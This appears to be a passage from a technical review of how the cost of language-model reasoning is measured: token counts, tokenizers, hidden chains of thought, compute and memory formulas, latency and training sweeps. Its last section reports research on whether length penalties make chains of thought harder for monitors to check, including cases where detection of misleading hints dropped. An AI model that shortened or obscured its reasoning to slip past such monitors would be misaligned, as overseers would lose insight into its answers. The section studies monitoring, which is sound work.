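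The cost of the same question also varies from run to run. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each AIME question. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest, and in the most extreme case, 9.7 times as many. A few expensive questions can also account for much of the average cost. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran Claude Fable 5 once on each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME. The median cost was 10 cents, but one problem cost $1.99, about 31% of the total bill.

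Chen and colleagues analysed cost separately from accuracy, so a reversal does not show which model is better value. Moon calculated the cost per correct answer, which was 2.5 cents for GPT-5.6 Terra and 21.6 cents for Fable. Like accuracy per token, this measure does not account for how much a user values additional correct answers. Fable solved all 30 problems and Terra solved 28, so Fable's two extra correct answers cost about $2.89 each, which is expensive for homework help but cheap for many professional uses.

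The number of output tokens can be a poor measure of what it costs to run an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses software tools. At each step, the model rereads the growing record of its work, and the user pays for that input. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort settings on tasks that each model solved at every setting. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol from low to extra-high effort on software tasks increased the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24, and input tokens accounted for $0.43 of the increase.

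Turning reasoning off did not always save money. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.58 times as much without reasoning as it did at low effort, and it averaged 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, so the exact ratio is uncertain. A length penalty that shortens the reasoning at each step could also raise the total cost if the agent then needs more steps.

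### Different tokenizers and hidden reasoning

Identical text from two models can have different token counts if the models use different tokenizers. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. The gap between the most and least compact tokenizers was about 20% to 50% for most kinds of text, but about 100% for strings of digits and for emojis. A reported 20% difference in token count between two model families could therefore come entirely from their tokenizers.

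The gap can be much larger outside English. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) reports that Tamil text needs 7.65 times as many tokens as the same content in English with Llama 3's tokenizer, but only 1.47 times as many with Gemma 3's. If the chain of thought is visible, an evaluator can recount all the text with one tokenizer. This gives a fairer measure of wordiness, but not of cost, because each model still generates text in its own tokens.

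Nobody can recount the tokens when the provider hides the chain of thought or shows only a summary. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* (2025) detects this by comparing visible characters with billed tokens. Open-weight models showed about 3 to 3.4 characters per billed token, as expected for complete text. Gemini models showed about one character per token, which suggests that Google condensed the reasoning to a third of its length. For OpenAI's models and most Claude models, the figure was about 0.3, and the visible text did not grow with the number of billed tokens.

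Some providers reported reasoning-token counts that covered only the summary or exceeded the total for the whole response. Nous Research therefore relied mainly on total billed output. When it needed a separate figure for hidden reasoning, it subtracted an estimate of the visible answer's length:

reasoning tokens = billed output tokens − answer characters / 3.1

For example, a response with 5,000 billed tokens and a 1,550-character answer has an estimated 4,500 reasoning tokens. If the tokenizer averages 2.5 characters per token, the true number is 4,380. The error is small when the reasoning is much longer than the answer. The estimate still depends on the provider's bill, which customers cannot check against the hidden text.

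With this approach, Nous Research found that open-weight models used about three times as many tokens as closed ones on simple knowledge questions, and less than twice as many on mathematics and logic puzzles. The sample included only five knowledge questions and six mathematics problems, and the models date from mid-2025.

### Accuracy against computation

For open-weight models, an evaluator can estimate the number of arithmetic operations needed to produce a response. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) reports such estimates for 19 models on five tests of mathematics and science. The estimates include operations for the parameters each model uses and for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones.

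Mixture-of-experts models led the resulting frontier, especially on the harder tests. Token counts understate their efficiency because a token from 3 billion active parameters counts the same as one from 27 billion, although the second takes about nine times as much computation, excluding attention. Some small models also reached the frontier by writing very long chains of thought. They matched models with more than 30 billion parameters while using less computation, but would have looked wasteful on a plot against tokens.

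The accuracies behind this frontier should be read with some caution. Prucs and colleagues generated one response per question and used a frequency penalty of 0.05, which makes a token less likely each time it appears. Under the usual definition, this penalty divides the odds of a token that has already appeared 100 times by about 150, so it could disrupt long responses. Several models scored far below their published results. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for example, scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, against a published 68.9%. Other differences in the test could explain these gaps, and the model that did best on the 2025 AIME came close to its published score.

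### Why cost grows faster than length

For every new token, the hardware reads stored data about all the earlier tokens, called the key-value cache. The ten-thousandth token requires about ten times as much of this reading as the thousandth. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, combine computation and memory reading in one formula. For a single response to a short question, it is approximately:

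cost = 2 × P × L + (r + I) × D × L²

P is the number of active parameters, L is the response length in tokens and D is the size of the cache per token. The constant r depends on the design of the attention step, and I is the number of operations the hardware can do in the time it takes to read one stored value. If the two parts of the formula are equal at 4,000 tokens, then compared with a 4,000-token response, an 8,000-token response costs three times as much and a 16,000-token response costs ten times as much.

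Average length can be a misleading measure of cost even when policies come from the same base model. Suppose one policy always writes 10,000 tokens, while another writes 1,000 on half of the questions and 19,000 on the rest. Both average 10,000, but the part of the cost that grows with the square of length is 81% higher for the second. Reporting the average squared length as well would reveal the difference.

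Estimates of how much attention adds to the work vary widely. Prucs and colleagues estimate that attention takes about 12% of the operations at 4,000 tokens and over half at 32,000. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that, beyond about 4,000 tokens, attention uses 10 to 1,000 times as many resources as the rest of the model. Their figure is higher mainly because it includes memory reads. They also assume that the hardware processes many requests at once, which share each read of the model's weights but need separate caches.

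Including memory in the cost makes small models look worse. Qwen3-32B has about 53 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but its cache for 32,000 tokens is only 2.3 times as large (8 gigabytes against 3.5). On the 2024 AIME, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 4-billion and 8-billion models at the same estimated cost, even when accuracy was below 40%. This result is much less favourable to small models with long chains of thought than Prucs and colleagues' frontier. Both groups calculate cost from formulas, so measurements on a busy server would be a useful check.

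The cost of a token also depends on how many requests share the hardware. *Token-as-a-Utility* calculates that, for one model and processor, the cost per output token falls by a factor of 22.5 as the number of simultaneous requests rises from 1 to 70. These differences affect the provider's costs but not what a customer pays at a fixed price per token. When a length penalty removes the longest responses, the provider may save proportionally more than its customers.

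### Tokens in sequence and in parallel

Delay grows with length because a model generates tokens one after another. In Liu and colleagues' timings of single responses, the original 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 7.1 milliseconds per token and the DLER version about 7.3. Delay was almost proportional to length in this test, although it grows faster than length in the formula for a busy server. With only one response to generate, reading the weights probably took most of the time, and that takes equally long for every token.

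A model can generate separate responses in parallel, and generating four with the DLER model took only about 3 seconds longer than generating one. Twenty parallel responses of 1,000 tokens have the same token count and output price as a single response of 20,000 tokens, but the single response could take nearly 20 times as long. An evaluator who cares about delay should measure it directly, with as many simultaneous requests as there will be in real use.

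### The cost of training a sweep

Testing five penalty weights normally requires five training runs, or 15 with three seeds each. Much of the expense comes from generating responses for the model to learn from. DLER uses 512 questions per step, 16 responses per question and at most 4,000 tokens per response. At those settings, 450 steps require about 3.7 million responses and up to 14.7 billion tokens.

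The resulting 7-billion-parameter policy used an average of 5,342 fewer tokens per question than the original across five tests. It would have to answer about 2.8 million questions to save 14.7 billion tokens, and about 14 million to offset a five-run sweep. These figures leave out the computation for updating the weights. A large service could offset the training quickly, but a research group that uses the policy only for tests never would.

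The type of penalty also affects how much computation training takes. Liu and colleagues note that a cutoff saves training time because the software stops each response at the limit. L1-Max and Laser have no cutoff, so the model must finish every response before the reward can account for its length. If those responses averaged 8,000 tokens, a run would generate at least twice as many tokens as one with a 4,000-token cutoff. DLER loses part of this saving because it generates more responses to replace questions whose answers all earned the same reward. Comparing penalties after the same number of training steps hides these differences.

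One training run can sometimes cover several weights, as with the effort values in Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. This avoids training a separate policy for each weight, but a policy trained on many settings at once may give different results from one trained on a single setting.

### Is shorter reasoning harder to check?

People and monitoring software read chains of thought to find out why a model gave an answer, and a length penalty might remove the parts they need. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models and three ways of rewarding shorter reasoning. They first measured how much a chain of thought helped other models predict the model's answers to similar questions. This benefit fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less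 consistently. They then added misleading hints or information about the user's views, and tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that these had changed the answer. The monitor mostly still could, but detection of misleading hints in medical questions fell sharply at the tightest length target, with one model's score dropping from 0.87 to 0.62 out of 1.

Earlier results also differ. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect of a word-count penalty on monitoring, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty made monitoring harder in simple artificial tasks. There is little direct evidence about human readers, since Lewis-Lim and colleagues used language models to read the reasoning. In an example from Nous Research, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens on one mathematics problem, while gpt-oss-120b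 averaged 268 and wrote in heavily abbreviated sentences. The shorter version takes less time to read, but a person may have to reconstruct steps that the longer one spells out.
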